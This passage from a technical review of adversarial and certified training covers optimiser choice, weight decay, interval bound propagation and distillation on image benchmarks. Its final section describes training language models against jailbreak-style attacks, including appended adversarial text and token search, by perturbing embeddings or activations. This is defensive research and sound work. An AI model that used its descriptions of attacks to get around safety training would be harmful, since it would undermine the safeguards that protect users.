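$$\|\nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_1) - \nabla L_\epsilon(\theta_2)\| \le \ell_{\theta\theta}\|\theta_1 - \theta_2\| + 2\epsilon\,\ell_{\theta x}$$

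The constants are of the same kind as in the earlier convergence bound. The first term on the right vanishes as the two sets of weights approach each other, but the second doesn't, so the gradient can jump where the worst alteration switches. Zhong and colleagues studied the same kind of jump for sparse attacks.

Their one-weight example has the loss $\log(1 + \exp(\theta x))$ and the input $x = 1$, which the attacker can change by up to $\epsilon$. The worst input is $1 + \epsilon$ when $\theta$ is positive and $1 - \epsilon$ when it is negative. The worst-case loss therefore has slope $(1+\epsilon)/2$ just to the right of $\theta = 0$ and $(1-\epsilon)/2$ just to the left. For $\epsilon = 0.6$, these slopes are 0.8 and 0.2. For $\epsilon = 1.2$, they are 1.1 and −0.1, so the minimum is at $\theta = 0$, where the model gives the same output for every input. The slope doesn't shrink near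 this minimum, so updates of a fixed size keep jumping across it.

Measurements on a ResNet-18 are consistent with this. During the first 2,000 updates, a larger $\epsilon$ made the gradients smaller, and the weights moved away from their starting point more slowly. During the last 2,000, a larger $\epsilon$ made the gradients larger, while in ordinary training they were almost zero. The network also ended in a sharper minimum, where the loss curved more steeply around the final weights. Liu and colleagues then shifted the weights in opposite directions and compared the alterations that PGD found for each version. The alterations differed greatly when the shift was along the direction of greatest curvature, but barely when it was in a random direction.

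These jumps come from taking a maximum, so a better attack wouldn't remove them, even if it always found that maximum. Liu and colleagues instead raised $\epsilon$ gradually from zero at the start of training. With a linear increase, a ResNet-18's accuracy under a 100-step Auto-PGD attack on the class scores rose from 43.40% to 44.55%. Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, tried a similar warm-up and saw no benefit, with 48.17–48.48% accuracy under AutoAttack against 48.51% without it. They tested the best checkpoint, while Liu and colleagues tested the final one, so Liu and colleagues' gain may have come from a reduction in robust overfitting.

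### Limiting each image's influence

Dabouei and colleagues designed an optimiser for noisy gradients called ENGM, short for example-normalised gradient descent with momentum. It caps how strongly any single image can influence an update. If $g_i$ is the weight gradient for image $i$ in a batch of $n$, and $\alpha$ is the largest norm allowed, the update is

$$w_i = \min\left(\frac{\alpha}{\|g_i\|}, 1\right), \qquad v \leftarrow \beta v + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i\, g_i, \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta v$$

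where $\beta$ is the momentum setting and $\eta$ the learning rate.

Suppose a model has one weight, and three images in a batch each give it a gradient of +1 while a fourth gives −20. The average is −4.25, so the fourth image alone determines its direction. With $\alpha = 2$, ENGM reduces the −20 to −2, and the average becomes +0.25. The more common method, clipping the batch average, would change −4.25 to −2 and leave the direction the same.

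They trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10 and changed only the update rule:

| Update rule | AutoAttack | Seconds per iteration |
|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 46.77% | 0.60 |
| The same, with the batch average clipped | 47.59% | 0.61 |
| N-ENGM | 48.06% | 0.75 |
| A-ENGM | 48.46% | 0.83 |
| ENGM | 49.24% | 5.06 |

Full ENGM gains 2.47 points but takes about 8.4 times as long per iteration, because it runs a separate backward pass for every image in the batch. Dabouei and colleagues noticed that the norm of an image's weight gradient is roughly a linear function of the norm of its input gradient. The two faster versions therefore estimate the weight-gradient norms from the input gradients, which a single backward pass gives for the whole batch. A-ENGM re-estimates the linear relation every 50 iterations, and N-ENGM assumes that the two norms are proportional. N-ENGM gets about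 half the gain and takes 25% more time.

Rescaling every image's gradient to the same norm gave 46.54%, slightly worse than plain SGD. The benefit therefore seems to come from restraining the largest gradients, since boosting the small ones as well removed it. ENGM also reduced robust overfitting. Accuracy under PGD-20 fell from 50.87% to 44.15% between the best and last checkpoints with SGD, and from 53.04% to 52.76% with ENGM. (The paper's own summary of the decline implies about 51% for that last figure.)

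Capping an image's gradient has the same effect as giving the image less weight in the training loss, and the versions that need less computation use such weights in practice. MART, described earlier, does nearly the opposite by putting extra weight on images that the network misclassifies. Yet adding ENGM to MART raised accuracy from 48.29% to 50.48%, so no simple rule about emphasising or ignoring hard images accounts for both methods.

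ENGM's gain depends on the attack. It averaged 2.15 points against infinity-norm attacks and 1.16 points against 2-norm attacks, whose alterations in these experiments were about a third as large overall. In ordinary training, ENGM did slightly worse than SGD. These results support the idea that ENGM corrects a problem the attack creates.

It is less clear how much of the gain would remain against a stronger baseline. Pang and colleagues reached 48.51% with plain SGD, using the same type of network and number of attack steps but dropping the learning rate later. That is higher than both lower-compute versions of ENGM and only 0.73 points below the full version.

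### Attacking the weights as well

Adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) tries to find weights that stay good when something disturbs them. Wu, Xia and Wang (2020), in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, had observed that as robust overfitting sets in, the loss around the current weights gets steeper. They therefore trained against the worst small change to the weights:

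$$\min_\theta \; \max_{v} \; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max_{\delta_i \in S} L(\theta + v, x_i + \delta_i, y_i), \qquad \|v_l\| \le \gamma\,\|\theta_l\| \text{ for each layer } l$$

The limit is relative because multiplying one layer's weights by 10 and dividing the next layer's by 10 leaves a ReLU network unchanged, so an absolute limit would have no fixed meaning. In their main experiments $\gamma$ was 0.005, or half a percent of each layer's norm. One iteration goes as follows:

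1. Attack the images with PGD-10, using the current weights.
2. Take one gradient step in the weights that *raises* the loss on the altered batch, and scale it to the allowed size.
3. Compute the weight gradient at these worsened weights.
4. Undo the worsening and apply that gradient to the original weights.

The extra step adds one forward and backward pass to the eleven or so that PGD-10 training already needs, and Wu and colleagues measured about 8% more training time. Under AutoAttack, their Wide ResNets on CIFAR-10 scored:

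| Training loss | Without AWP | With AWP |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 51.10% | 54.23% |

AWP's reported gain over TRADES is probably overstated. The 53.08% baseline matches the leaderboard score of the original TRADES network, which was trained with a weight decay of 0.0002, whereas the AWP runs used 0.0005. Pang and colleagues retrained TRADES at 0.0005 and reached 53.94%, which would reduce AWP's gain to about 2.2 points.

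The gains from AWP and ENGM partly add up. On a ResNet-18 trained with TRADES and AWP, ENGM raised accuracy from 50.12% to 51.93%. On a Wide ResNet it raised accuracy from 56.17% to 57.45%, although the baseline there is the published AWP result, not a rerun. Both gains are smaller than the 2.47 points that ENGM added to standard training.

By the definitions used here, AWP belongs to the outer half of adversarial training, because it changes how gradients become new weights. But its benefit comes from a second maximisation, an attack on the weights that takes very little compute. The quality of that maximisation matters. Random weight changes gave almost no benefit at sizes up to $\gamma = 0.3$, sixty times larger than the adversarial ones, and larger random changes reduced robustness. But taking 5 or 10 steps to find the worst weights gave almost the same result as taking one. In its default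 form, AWP doesn't change the attack on the images, because PGD runs before the weights change.

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), which Foret and colleagues introduced in the same year, maximises over weight changes in a similar way, but its original version trains on *unaltered* images:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \; \max_{\|v\| \le \rho} L(\theta + v, x, y)$$

Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, asked how much robustness sharpness-aware minimisation gives without adversarial examples. For a layer that computes $Wx$, a change $\delta$ in the input shifts the result by $W\delta$ and a change $v$ in the weights shifts it by $vx$, so a network that tolerates one might also tolerate the other. They tested with AutoAttack at a 2-norm limit of 32/255, a quarter of the limit Wu and colleagues used for that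 norm.

| Training method | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | 76.0% | 3.4% |
| SAM | 78.7% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial training, infinity norm | 58.3% | 52.4% |
| Adversarial training, 2-norm | 64.2% | 57.5% |

SAM adds 22 points of robustness against small image alterations without losing accuracy on unaltered images, but even for alterations this small, its gain is less than half that of adversarial training.

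Their theory explains why, using a simple linear model in which one feature usually predicts the label correctly and is hard to alter, while many others are weakly informative, with mean $\eta$, and easy to alter. Adversarial training multiplies the robust feature's weight, relative to the others, by $\eta/(\eta - \epsilon)$. SAM multiplies it by about $1 + \tfrac{2}{3}\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ now limits the weight change. With $\eta = 0.1$ and $\epsilon = 0.05$, adversarial training doubles the relative weight and SAM raises it by 0.17%. Deep networks don't follow this model closely, but its result matches the experimental finding that changes to the weight update can't replace the attack.

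### SGD, AdamW, SAM and Muon under one attack

*When Muon Optimizer Meets Adversarial Training*, by Yan, Huang and colleagues, gives the broadest comparison of optimisers, testing four on CIFAR-10 with the same ten-step training attack. For SAM, they perturbed the weights during training on altered images, so their version of SAM is closely related to AWP.

AdamW divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large its gradients have been, so that weights with small gradients still move. Muon, which Jordan and colleagues introduced in 2024, evens out directions in a whole weight matrix instead of single weights. It keeps a momentum matrix $M$ of accumulated gradients. Any such matrix has a singular value decomposition $M = P\Sigma V^\top$, in which the diagonal entries of $\Sigma$ give its strength along each of a set of perpendicular directions. Muon sets all those strengths to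 1:

$$M \leftarrow \mu M + G, \qquad U = PV^\top, \qquad W \leftarrow (1 - \eta\lambda)W - \eta U$$

Here $G$ is the new gradient, $\mu$ the momentum setting and $\lambda$ the weight decay. Computing the decomposition exactly would be slow, so Muon starts from $X = M/\|M\|_F$ and repeats $X \leftarrow \tfrac{3}{2}X - \tfrac{1}{2}XX^\top X$ a few times. Each repetition replaces every singular value $s$ with $1.5s - 0.5s^3$, which pushes it towards 1.

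For example, let $M$ be a diagonal matrix with entries 3 and 0.3. SGD moves ten times as far along the first direction as along the second. Muon first scales the entries to 0.995 and 0.0995. After five repetitions the smaller entry is 0.66, and after eight it exceeds 0.99, so the steps in the two directions are nearly equal.

The next table gives the best checkpoint's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for networks trained and tested with infinity-norm perturbations. Yan and colleagues ran SAM on only two of the networks.

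| Network | SGD | AdamW | Muon | SAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PreActResNet-18 | 45.81% | 39.64% | 43.86% | |
| WRN-34-10 (Wide ResNet) | 44.11% | 42.47% | 46.71% | 46.08% |
| WRN-34-20 (twice as wide) | 41.12% | 42.59% | 46.58% | |
| ViT-B (vision transformer) | 30.97% | 12.12% | 30.36% | 28.08% |
| ViT-L (larger transformer) | 34.26% | 12.85% | 31.79% | |

SGD does best on the small network and on both transformers, and Muon does best on the wide networks. AdamW is last in every row but one, and on the transformers it barely beats the 10% expected from guessing. Muon's lead over AdamW ranges from 4 to 19 points across networks.

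SAM preserved robustness best. On WRN-34-10, it scored 46.20% at the end of training, while Muon fell to 43.81% and SGD to 37.23%. On ViT-B, Muon dropped by more than ten points and SAM improved slightly. SAM's second backward pass made training about 12% slower than with Muon in the one case where Yan and colleagues timed both.

A ResNet-50 was trained on ImageNet against infinity-norm and 1-norm attacks together, then tested on 2,000 validation images. Its accuracy under the infinity-norm attack was 22.22% with SGD, 19.04% with Muon and 7.62% with AdamW. Muon's advantage on wide CIFAR-10 networks didn't carry over to ImageNet, though this was a single network with little tuning.

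Yan and colleagues explain Muon's behaviour with a bound on the spectral norm (largest singular value) of each weight matrix. Each update has a spectral norm of about 1 and weight decay shrinks the weights, so a matrix's norm can never exceed its starting value or roughly $1/\lambda$, whichever is larger. With their settings the bound is above 2,000, but the measured norms stayed between about 1 and 55, so the bound can't explain differences in robustness. AdamW even had the smallest norms on PreActResNet-18, where it was the least robust.

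The ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value fits the results better. On that network, it stayed near 5 with SGD and Muon but grew to about 50 with AdamW. This is only a correlation across three optimisers.

### Was each optimiser equally well tuned?

A more ordinary explanation for the wide-network results is that SGD ran with poor settings. Yan and colleagues list a single initial learning rate for convolutional networks, 1.0, and a single one for transformers, 0.001. The rate of 1.0 is ten times the usual one for SGD on CIFAR-10. They changed AdamW's settings on ViT-L after it failed there, and used different rates on ImageNet, but they report no search over settings for each optimiser.

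Yan and colleagues' SGD networks got less robust as they got wider, going from 45.81% to 44.11% to 41.12%. Other studies find that wider networks are more robust. Pang and colleagues, who used a learning rate of 0.1, reached 48.51% with a ResNet-18, 52.19% with a WRN-34-10 and 53.26% with a WRN-34-20. Their WRN-34-10 is eight points more robust than Yan and colleagues' SGD version and more than five points more robust than the Muon version. The schedules differed too, but it's hard to conclude from these runs that Muon beats well-tuned SGD. Muon may instead just tolerate a high learning rate better, which would still be useful.

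AdamW's deficit has more support. Pang and colleagues compared optimisers under their own settings, with PGD-10 as the training attack:

| Optimiser | ResNet-18, unaltered | ResNet-18, AutoAttack | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGD with momentum | 82.52% | 48.51% | 52.19% |
| Adam | 83.20% | 44.04% | 46.52% |
| AdamW | 81.68% | 42.39% | 45.79% |

On the ResNet-18, switching from standard SGD to AdamW lowered robustness by about six points and accuracy on unaltered images by less than one point. Adam had the highest accuracy on unaltered images, but its accuracy under attack was 4.5 points lower than SGD's. Nesterov momentum and two other variants of SGD scored within 0.6 points of the standard version.

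Similar gaps appear even without adversarial training. *Understanding the robustness difference between stochastic gradient descent and adaptive gradient methods* (2023) reports that models trained with the two kinds of optimiser differ little in ordinary accuracy but considerably in robustness. *Adaptive versus Standard Descent Methods and Robustness Against Adversarial Examples* (2019) constructs a learning problem in which SGD provably finds a more robust solution than adaptive methods such as Adam. The constructed problem shows only that such a gap is possible and that poor tuning need not be the cause.

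### Weight decay

Pang and colleagues found that weight decay, which most papers mention only in passing, had the largest effect in their experiments. They trained WRN-34-10 and WRN-34-20 on CIFAR-10 with three weight decay values common in published work, and changed nothing else.

| Weight decay | WRN-34-10, unaltered | WRN-34-10, AutoAttack | WRN-34-20, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 85.87% | 46.43% | 47.58% |
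| 0.0002 | 86.14% | 48.72% | 49.03% |
| 0.0005 | 86.07% | 52.19% | 53.26% |

On the narrower network, robust accuracy rises by 5.76 points. That is about twice what multi-step search added over a good one-step attack in Pan and Yao's benchmark, and it needs no extra computation. Accuracy on unaltered images hardly changes, so measuring it would not reveal a bad choice.

Some of the difference could come from robust overfitting, which started earlier with less weight decay. To check this, Pang and colleagues trained with the two smaller weight decays again but cut the learning rate at epoch 40, just before robustness began to fall. Those networks were as accurate on unaltered images as the one with a weight decay of 0.0005, but still less robust. Dabouei and colleagues suspect that strong weight decay limits how much the few images with very large gradients influence SGD's updates. ENGM limits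 their influence directly, and its results depended less on weight decay, as this explanation predicts.

Weight decay may also account for part of AdamW's deficit. At each update, AdamW shrinks the weights by a fraction equal to the learning rate times the weight decay. Pang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.0001 for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD. If they left weight decay at its default of 0.0005, AdamW shrank the weights at least a thousand times more slowly than SGD did, so it had almost no weight decay. Testing AdamW with much larger weight decay would show whether it is worse for robustness or only under-regularised.

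Other basic settings mattered less:

- **Batch size.** On WRN-34-10, going from 128 to 512 images lowered accuracy under PGD-10 from 56.60% to 50.17%. Raising the learning rate in proportion recovered most of the loss, to 55.49%.
- **Label smoothing.** Moderate smoothing added up to 0.8 points under AutoAttack.
- **Learning-rate warm-up.** Starting with a low rate and raising it made no clear difference.
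- **Batch normalisation during the attack.** Using stored statistics instead of the current batch's raised accuracy on unaltered images by one to two points and changed AutoAttack accuracy by at most 0.34.

### Consequences for published comparisons of attacks

Pang and colleagues tabulated the settings used by 21 published adversarial training methods. Four used a weight decay of 0.0001, nine used 0.0002 and eight used 0.0005. Training lasted from 30 to 300 epochs. Many papers copy competing methods' scores from the original publications, so differences in weight decay alone may explain a new attack's apparent lead of two or three points.

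The dispute over TRADES shows how mismatched settings can reverse a ranking. The original TRADES code uses a weight decay of 0.0002 and stored batch statistics during the attack, while Rice and colleagues' code for standard adversarial training uses 0.0005 and current batch statistics. When Pang and colleagues ran each method on WRN-34-10 with its own settings, TRADES scored 51.54% and standard adversarial training 52.19%. When both methods used a weight decay of 0.0005 and current batch statistics, TRADES scored 53.83% and led by 1.64 points.

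Retesting can also overturn claims about the training attack. Fairer settings and a stronger test favour full-strength PGD over friendly adversarial training, which stops PGD early and had looked competitive. Under matched settings on a ResNet-18, stopping early lowered accuracy by at most 0.93 points under PGD-10 but by 1.9 to 2.6 points under AutoAttack. On WRN-34-10, it lowered accuracy under AutoAttack by 2.0 to 2.8 points.

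The measured value of a stronger attack depends on weight decay too. Pang and colleagues also trained WRN-34-10 with the one-step method of Wong and colleagues:

| Training attack | Weight decay 0.0002 | Weight decay 0.0005 |
|---|---|---|
| One step with a random start | 42.99% | 44.06% |
| PGD-10 | 48.72% | 52.19% |

PGD leads one-step training by 5.7 points at the lower weight decay and 8.1 at the higher one. These gaps overstate the effect of the attack, because the one-step runs lasted 15 epochs and the PGD runs 110. If the two figures came from different papers, differences in weight decay alone could put the lead anywhere from 4.7 to 9.2 points. Pan and Yao's benchmark avoids this by giving every method the same weight decay, although one shared value can still suit some attacks better than others. Tuning weight decay separately for each attack, with the same number of trial runs,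 would be fairer.

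## Does the pattern hold in certified training and in language models?

Certified training replaces the attack, which can only underestimate the worst-case loss, with a calculation that gives a provable upper limit on that loss. A more accurate inner calculation has often produced less robust networks here, because it made the outer minimisation harder. In language models, searching over text takes so much computation that researchers often train against perturbations that no text could produce, and hope this also protects against attacks made of real text.

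### Bounding the loss instead of attacking

For any image, the true worst-case loss lies between two computable numbers:

$$L(\theta, x+\delta_{\text{PGD}}, y) \;\le\; \max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y) \;\le\; \overline{L}(\theta, x, y)$$

Adversarial training lowers a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and certified training lowers an upper bound. If the upper bound is low enough, no attack within the allowed perturbations can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) illustrates the danger of relying on the lower bound. On a small network, 200 PGD steps with ten restarts failed to change the predicted class of a handwritten eight, but an exhaustive search found an allowed perturbation that made the network classify it as a two.

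The usual measure of success is certified accuracy, the share of test images for which a verification program proves that the network classifies every allowed alteration correctly. It cannot exceed true robust accuracy.

The simplest upper bound comes from interval bound propagation (IBP), which tracks the lowest and highest value that each unit in the network could take. If a layer computes $Wz + b$ and its inputs lie within $r$ of a centre $\mu$, then

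$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\,r$$

where $|W|$ contains the absolute values of the weights. A ReLU is then applied to both ends of each interval.

For example, suppose a network receives the earlier input $(0.5, -0.2)$ with $\epsilon = 0.1$ and has two hidden units, $h_1 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - 2x_2)$ and $h_2 = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 - x_2)$. Its margin is $h_1 - h_2$.

1. The inputs lie in $[0.4, 0.6]$ and $[-0.3, -0.1]$.
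2. The hidden units have centres 0.9 and 0.7. Their half-widths are $0.1 \times (1+2) = 0.3$ and $0.1 \times (1+1) = 0.2$, so their intervals are $[0.6, 1.2]$ and $[0.5, 0.9]$. Both are positive, so the ReLUs change nothing.
3. The lowest possible margin is therefore $0.6 - 0.9 = -0.3$, and IBP can't certify the input.

The network is robust here because its margin simplifies to $-x_2$, which is never below 0.1. IBP fails to show this because it treats the hidden units as independent, and the two extremes it combines would need $x_2$ to be $-0.1$ and $-0.3$ at once. The logistic loss is 0.60 on the unaltered input and 0.64 at the true worst case, but IBP's bound is 0.85.

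Training can close this gap by changing the weights. A network with a single hidden unit that computes $-x_2$ gives the same margins on this box, and IBP's bound for it is exact. In 2018, Gowal and colleagues found that networks adapt in this way until a loose bound becomes tight. Certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 rose from a previous best of 21.78% to 32.04%, and computing the bounds took only about two forward passes. Success depended on the outer minimisation, though, because Gowal and colleagues had to raise $\epsilon$ slowly from zero, and they mixed the bound with the ordinary loss, whose share they gradually reduced.

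### Why tighter bounds trained worse networks

Other methods, usually called relaxations, track how units depend on each other and so give tighter bounds. They certify more images when applied to a finished, normally trained network, but Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) found in *On the Paradox of Certified Training* that training with them produces worse networks. In the table below, tightness is the area under the curve of certified accuracy against $\epsilon$ on one normally trained network. A continuous bound doesn't jump when the weights change slightly, and sensitivity is explained below. The last two columns give certified accuracy after training convolutional networks with each bound, at $\epsilon = 0.3$ on MNIST and 8/255 on CIFAR-10.

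| Bound | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 0.73 | Yes | Yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | No | Yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | No | No | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| DeepZ | 3.00 | Yes | No | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | No | No | 70.2% | Out of memory |

hBox is provably tighter than IBP, so on any given weights it certifies every image that IBP certifies. The best weights for IBP would therefore score at least as well under hBox, and a perfect optimiser could never do worse with hBox. Yet on a fully connected MNIST network, training with hBox reached 57.0% and training with IBP reached 74.0%. hBox's lower score must come from the outer minimisation failing to find good weights.

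Jovanović and colleagues trace the difficulty to continuity and sensitivity. A bound can jump, for example, in a network with one weight $w$ that outputs $\mathrm{ReLU}(x + w) + 1$ for inputs between $-1$ and $1$. For $w$ between $-1$ and $1$, the network's lowest output is 1, and IBP's bound is exactly 1. CROWN replaces the ReLU with a straight line beneath it, and the choice of line depends on whether the ReLU's input reaches further below zero or above it. When $w$ is zero or less, CROWN's bound is 1. When $w$ is positive, the line changes and the bound becomes $w$, so it drops from 1 to 0 as $w$ passes zero. If $w$ is 0.1 and training aims to raise the bound, following the gradient increases $w$, although decreasing it by 0.1 would lift the bound to 1. CROWN is tighter than IBP on most real networks, but not on this one.

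Sensitivity describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by $t$ along a fixed direction, IBP's bounds are piecewise linear in $t$. With DeepZ or CROWN, the bounds are ratios of polynomials in $t$ whose degree can reach $2 \cdot 3^B M^{B+1}$, where $M$ is the number of units per layer and $B$ grows with depth. With three weight layers of 100 units each, $B$ is 1 and the limit is 60,000. Real networks may not come near that limit, but a function of such high degree can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

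The table fits this account, but it compares only five bounds that differ in many ways. A better test added jumps to IBP on purpose. Jovanović and colleagues widened every interval before each ReLU by up to $\omega$, either smoothly or in a way that produced jumps, and trained on MNIST:

| Version of IBP | $\omega = 1$ | $\omega = 2$ |
|---|---|---|
| Widened smoothly | 80.0% | 73.4% |
| Widened with few jumps | 81.8% | 78.3% |
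| Widened with very many jumps | 57.0% | 11.3% |

Both versions with jumps are strictly tighter than the smooth one. A few jumps did no harm, and the tighter bound performed better. Very many jumps cancelled that advantage. At $\omega = 2$, certified accuracy fell to about what a network would get by always predicting the same digit.

Jovanović and colleagues tried to fix the tight bounds by redesigning them, but improving one property often worsened another, and none of their modified bounds beat IBP.

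### Do tighter bounds pay off once the outer problem is easier?

Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, kept the tight bounds and changed the optimisation. They replaced the loss at the current weights with its average over nearby weights:

$$L_\sigma(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{\xi \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2 I)}\; L(\theta + \xi)$$

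This smoothing averages the loss over random weights, whereas the loss smoothing for sparse attacks mostly used softer labels. In the one-weight example, the jump at zero becomes a steep slope about as wide as $\sigma$, so the gradient near it points towards the better side. If $\sigma$ is too small, the landscape stays rough, and if it is too large, the useful minima disappear along with the roughness.

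Nobody can compute this average exactly for a network, so they estimated its gradient in two ways. PGPE measures the loss at pairs of weights $\theta + \xi$ and $\theta - \xi$ and needs no gradients. RGS averages the gradients at a few randomly shifted weights (two in their experiments). These are the certified accuracies of a tiny network on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$. DeepPoly is mathematically the same bound as CROWN.

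| Bound | Ordinary gradients | PGPE | RGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 91.23% | 87.02% | 90.46% |
| CROWN-IBP | 88.76% | 90.23% | 90.71% |
| DeepPoly | 90.04% | 91.53% | 91.88% |

Switching from IBP to DeepPoly loses 1.19 points with ordinary gradients but gains 1.42 points with RGS. Whether a more accurate inner calculation helps or hurts therefore depends on the outer procedure. The RGS column is a fairer comparison than PGPE, because PGPE started from adversarially trained weights.

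Tightening the bound further brought little improvement. On an even smaller network of 1,100 weights, DeepPoly reached 68.47% with ordinary gradients and 85.00% with PGPE. $\alpha$-CROWN, a tighter bound that can't be trained with ordinary gradients, reached 85.15%.

The paradox also does not hold in all of Balauca and colleagues' results. On a five-layer network trained on CIFAR-10 at 2/255, DeepPoly with ordinary gradients certified 53.16% of images, while IBP certified only 45.36%. Smoothing raised DeepPoly to 54.91%. Most of the improvement came from the tighter bound, perhaps because IBP's errors multiply from layer to layer and so affect deeper networks more.

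At 8/255, however, IBP certified 29.12% on the same type of network, while DeepPoly with smoothing certified 25.25%. Starting the smoothed training from IBP's finished weights raised DeepPoly's result to 29.25%, too little above IBP's to mean much. Balauca and colleagues suspect that training against large perturbations needs the strong regularisation that IBP imposes as a side effect, since without it too many units become hard to bound. Tight bounds also take a lot of computation, too much for them to use DeepPoly on the seven-layer network that most of the field uses.

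### Certified training in 2025 and 2026

The most successful methods now mix the two estimates of the worst case. MTL-IBP, for example, trains on

$$(1-\alpha)\, L_{\text{PGD}} + \alpha\, L_{\text{IBP}}$$

The result is no longer a guaranteed upper bound, but it can be closer to the true worst case than either part. A verifier still checks the finished network, so the certificates remain valid.

In *CTBENCH*, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024) retrained and tuned the main methods in one codebase. Two newer methods distil knowledge from an adversarially trained teacher of the same architecture. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (De Palma, 2026) introduces CC-Dist, which makes the student's internal features resemble the teacher's. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) introduces AD-CERT, which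 keeps IBP and the PGD attack but replaces the correct label in the adversarial part of the loss with the teacher's prediction on the unaltered image. The table gives results on CIFAR-10.

| Training method | Unaltered images, trained at 2/255 | Certified at 2/255 | Certified at 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 88.67% | About 0% | About 0% |
| IBP | 67.49% | 55.99% | 35.28% |
| MTL-IBP | 78.82% | 64.41% | 35.41% |
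| CC-Dist | 81.55% | 64.60% | 35.52% |
| AD-CERT | 79.21% | 65.08% | 35.84% |

The zeros for PGD mean only that the verifier couldn't prove anything about the first ten images within 1,000 seconds each. At 2/255, the PGD network still kept 72.41% accuracy under AutoAttack, while IBP's network kept only 56.10% under attacks of similar strength. Overestimating the worst case makes proofs possible, but at this radius it greatly reduces actual robustness.

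Mixing in the attack improves on IBP by more than eight points at 2/255 and by 0.13 points at 8/255. Distillation, a change to the training loss, then adds less than a point. Such small gains are hard to trust because tuning can change results by more than that. When Melis and colleagues retrained CC-Dist with their own teacher and settings, its certified accuracy at 2/255 was 59.80%, nearly five points below the published score.

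Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, show how much tuning matters. They searched for each method's best combinations of ordinary and certified accuracy, with 300 trial runs per benchmark. Older methods did much better than their reputation suggested. At 2/255, CROWN-IBP gained nearly six points of accuracy on unaltered images over the best published results. At 8/255, every method they tested, including plain IBP, was the best choice for some balance of the two accuracies. Much of the older methods' improvement came from outer choices, such as a slower transition from the ordinary loss to the certified one, which later work had dropped as unnecessary. Attack settings also mattered for the methods that include an attack.

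Their search also independently supported the link between tightness and radius. CROWN-IBP can blend its tighter bound with plain IBP, and the best setting kept more of the tight bound at a radius of 2/255 but almost none at 8/255. Absolute numbers across this field call for caution because researchers commonly tune on the test set. When Kaulen and colleagues tuned on separate images instead, the results were worse in every case.

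Another line of work avoids the difficult inner calculation by restricting the network. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, and a large enough gap between class scores proves robustness within a certain distance. The difficulty then moves to the weight update, which must keep each weight matrix orthogonal (so that it preserves lengths) while still learning. In *LipNeXt*, Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026) update the weights by small rotations:

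$$X \leftarrow X \exp(\Delta)$$

with $\Delta$ antisymmetric, meaning that flipping the matrix across its diagonal reverses every sign. Because each $\Delta$ is small, a few terms of the exponential's series suffice, and an exact correction once per epoch removes the accumulated error. Together with a redesigned architecture, this let them train networks of one to two billion weights and raised certified accuracy on ImageNet by up to 8% over earlier networks of this kind. The guarantees cover the 2-norm, so the scores aren't comparable with those above.

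### Training language models on continuous perturbations

A language model converts each token of text, which is a word or piece of a word, into a vector called an embedding. An attacker who writes text must choose whole tokens. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about $10^{94}$ ways to fill just 20 positions, and PGD has no intermediate points between tokens to step through. Search methods exist, but running one for every weight update takes a lot of computation.

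Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024), in *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, therefore let the attack move the embeddings themselves, which is orders of magnitude more efficient. Their method, CAT, combines two losses. In outline, if $e(x)$ stands for the embeddings of a harmful request, it minimises

$$\max_{\|\delta\| \le \epsilon} L_{\text{safe}}(\theta, e(x)+\delta) \; + \; L_{\text{useful}}(\theta)$$

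The first term trains the model to behave safely when the attack shifts the embeddings. The second is ordinary fine-tuning on useful conversations. Latent adversarial training applies the same idea to intermediate layers by perturbing their activations, as *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) describes.

Xhonneux and Günnemann report that robustness to these continuous attacks can extend to attacks written in text. This is encouraging because the model never saw a text attack in training, but it doesn't establish how reliably the protection transfers. Later work suggests that the protection is incomplete. A method called MixAT adds some text attacks to the continuous ones to improve robustness further, and according to *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models* (2026), its running time stays comparable to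 CAT's. It may therefore be worth including a small number of compute-intensive searches for text attacks.

Theory partly explains the transfer. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) studies a simplified model that learns a task from worked examples in its prompt. Training perturbs the embeddings of the examples, while the attacker alters the last few examples themselves. The training still protects the model against these changes to its input. However, the simplified model converts inputs to embeddings with a linear map, so small input changes produce small embedding changes, whereas swapping one token for another in a language model may produce a large one.

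When attacks append text to a request, training on shorter additions can also protect against longer ones. The length covered can grow with the square of the training length, so doubling the training length would cover attacks about four times as long as before. If this holds widely, the attacks used in training don't need to be as long as the longest one a model will face.

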